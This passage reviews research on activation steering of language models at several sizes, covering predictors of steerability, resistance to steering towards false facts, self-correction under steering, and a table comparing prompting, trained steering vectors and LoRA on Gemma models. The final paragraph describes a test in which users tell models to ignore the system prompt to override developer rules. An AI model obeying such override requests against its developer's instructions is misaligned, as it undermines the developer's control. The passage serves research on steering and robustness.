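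This may explain a disagreement about whether anyone can predict how well steering will work. Bas and Novak found no relationship between the size of the average difference and the success of steering (a correlation of −0.05), but the size of the average doesn't measure how widely the individual differences scatter around it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that measures of how well the positive and negative examples separate correlate with steerability across model families. Larger models should be easier to steer towards a behaviour if they represent it more consistently, but neither paper's result establishes that they do.

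Larger models may be harder to steer towards false facts. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, describes an attempt to make Gemma 3 models say that a caracara, which is a falcon, is an owl. Smaller models gave the wrong answer at steering strengths that left their coding ability mostly intact, while larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. On two more questions, tried only on the three smallest models, the range of usable strengths again narrowed with size. The test was informal, with a vector from a single pair of words and five coding questions. The post suggests that larger models may recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, which would make a push at one layer easier to override. That explanation wouldn't necessarily apply to a tone or a persona.

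Large models can also sometimes correct themselves while steering continues. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards irrelevant topics, adjusting the strength so that first attempts at an answer scored about 30 out of 100. Llama 3.3 70B openly restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 per cent of responses, while the other four models, from 2B to 27B, did so in less than 1 per cent. Telling the 70B model to get back on track if it went off topic raised its rate to 14.8 per cent. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. McKenzie and colleagues can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training, and they counted only corrections that the model put into words.

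### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning at four sizes

For a developer, the practical question is how steering compares with other ways of getting the same behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to Gemma 3 12B and 27B. The models had to work a given concept, such as terms related to apple trees, into their answers. Each answer received a combined score from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was.

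For each concept, the team trained a steering vector and a LoRA adapter on 72 pairs of responses, one with the concept and one without. The table also gives the earlier AxBench scores for an untrained vector, which is the average difference in activations. The figures for the 2B and 9B models are averages over two sets of concepts.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
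|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Average difference | 0.24 | 0.24 | not tested | not tested |

Comparing the 9B and 12B models doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the model generation, the concepts and the maximum answer length also changed. Within each generation, the trained vector worked slightly better in the larger model, while the average difference did equally badly at 2B and 9B. These results don't support the idea that small models are easier to steer.

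Steering is more competitive with prompting in a small model, even though the larger model's steered answers score higher. At 2B parameters, the trained vector did almost as well as a prompt, and LoRA did better than either. At 9B, prompting did much better than both, because the larger model was much better at following instructions.

The LoRA scores are surprisingly low at the larger sizes, and the team suggests that a longer search for good settings might raise them. Training the added vector instead of using the average difference roughly tripled the score, so the average difference's poor results don't show that adding a vector is too crude a method. Gröger and colleagues' shift adapters, which are also trained vectors, came close to LoRA too.

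Steering has a clearer advantage when a user tries to override the developer's wishes. Wu, Yu and colleagues used system prompts and trained vectors to stop the Gemma models from following 20 rules about their output, then had users tell the models to ignore the system prompt. On the same scale from 0 to 2, the system prompt in its better placement scored 0.43 at 12B and 0.28 at 27B, while the vector scored 0.87 and 0.73. The team attributes this to larger models being better at following instructions, including the user's.
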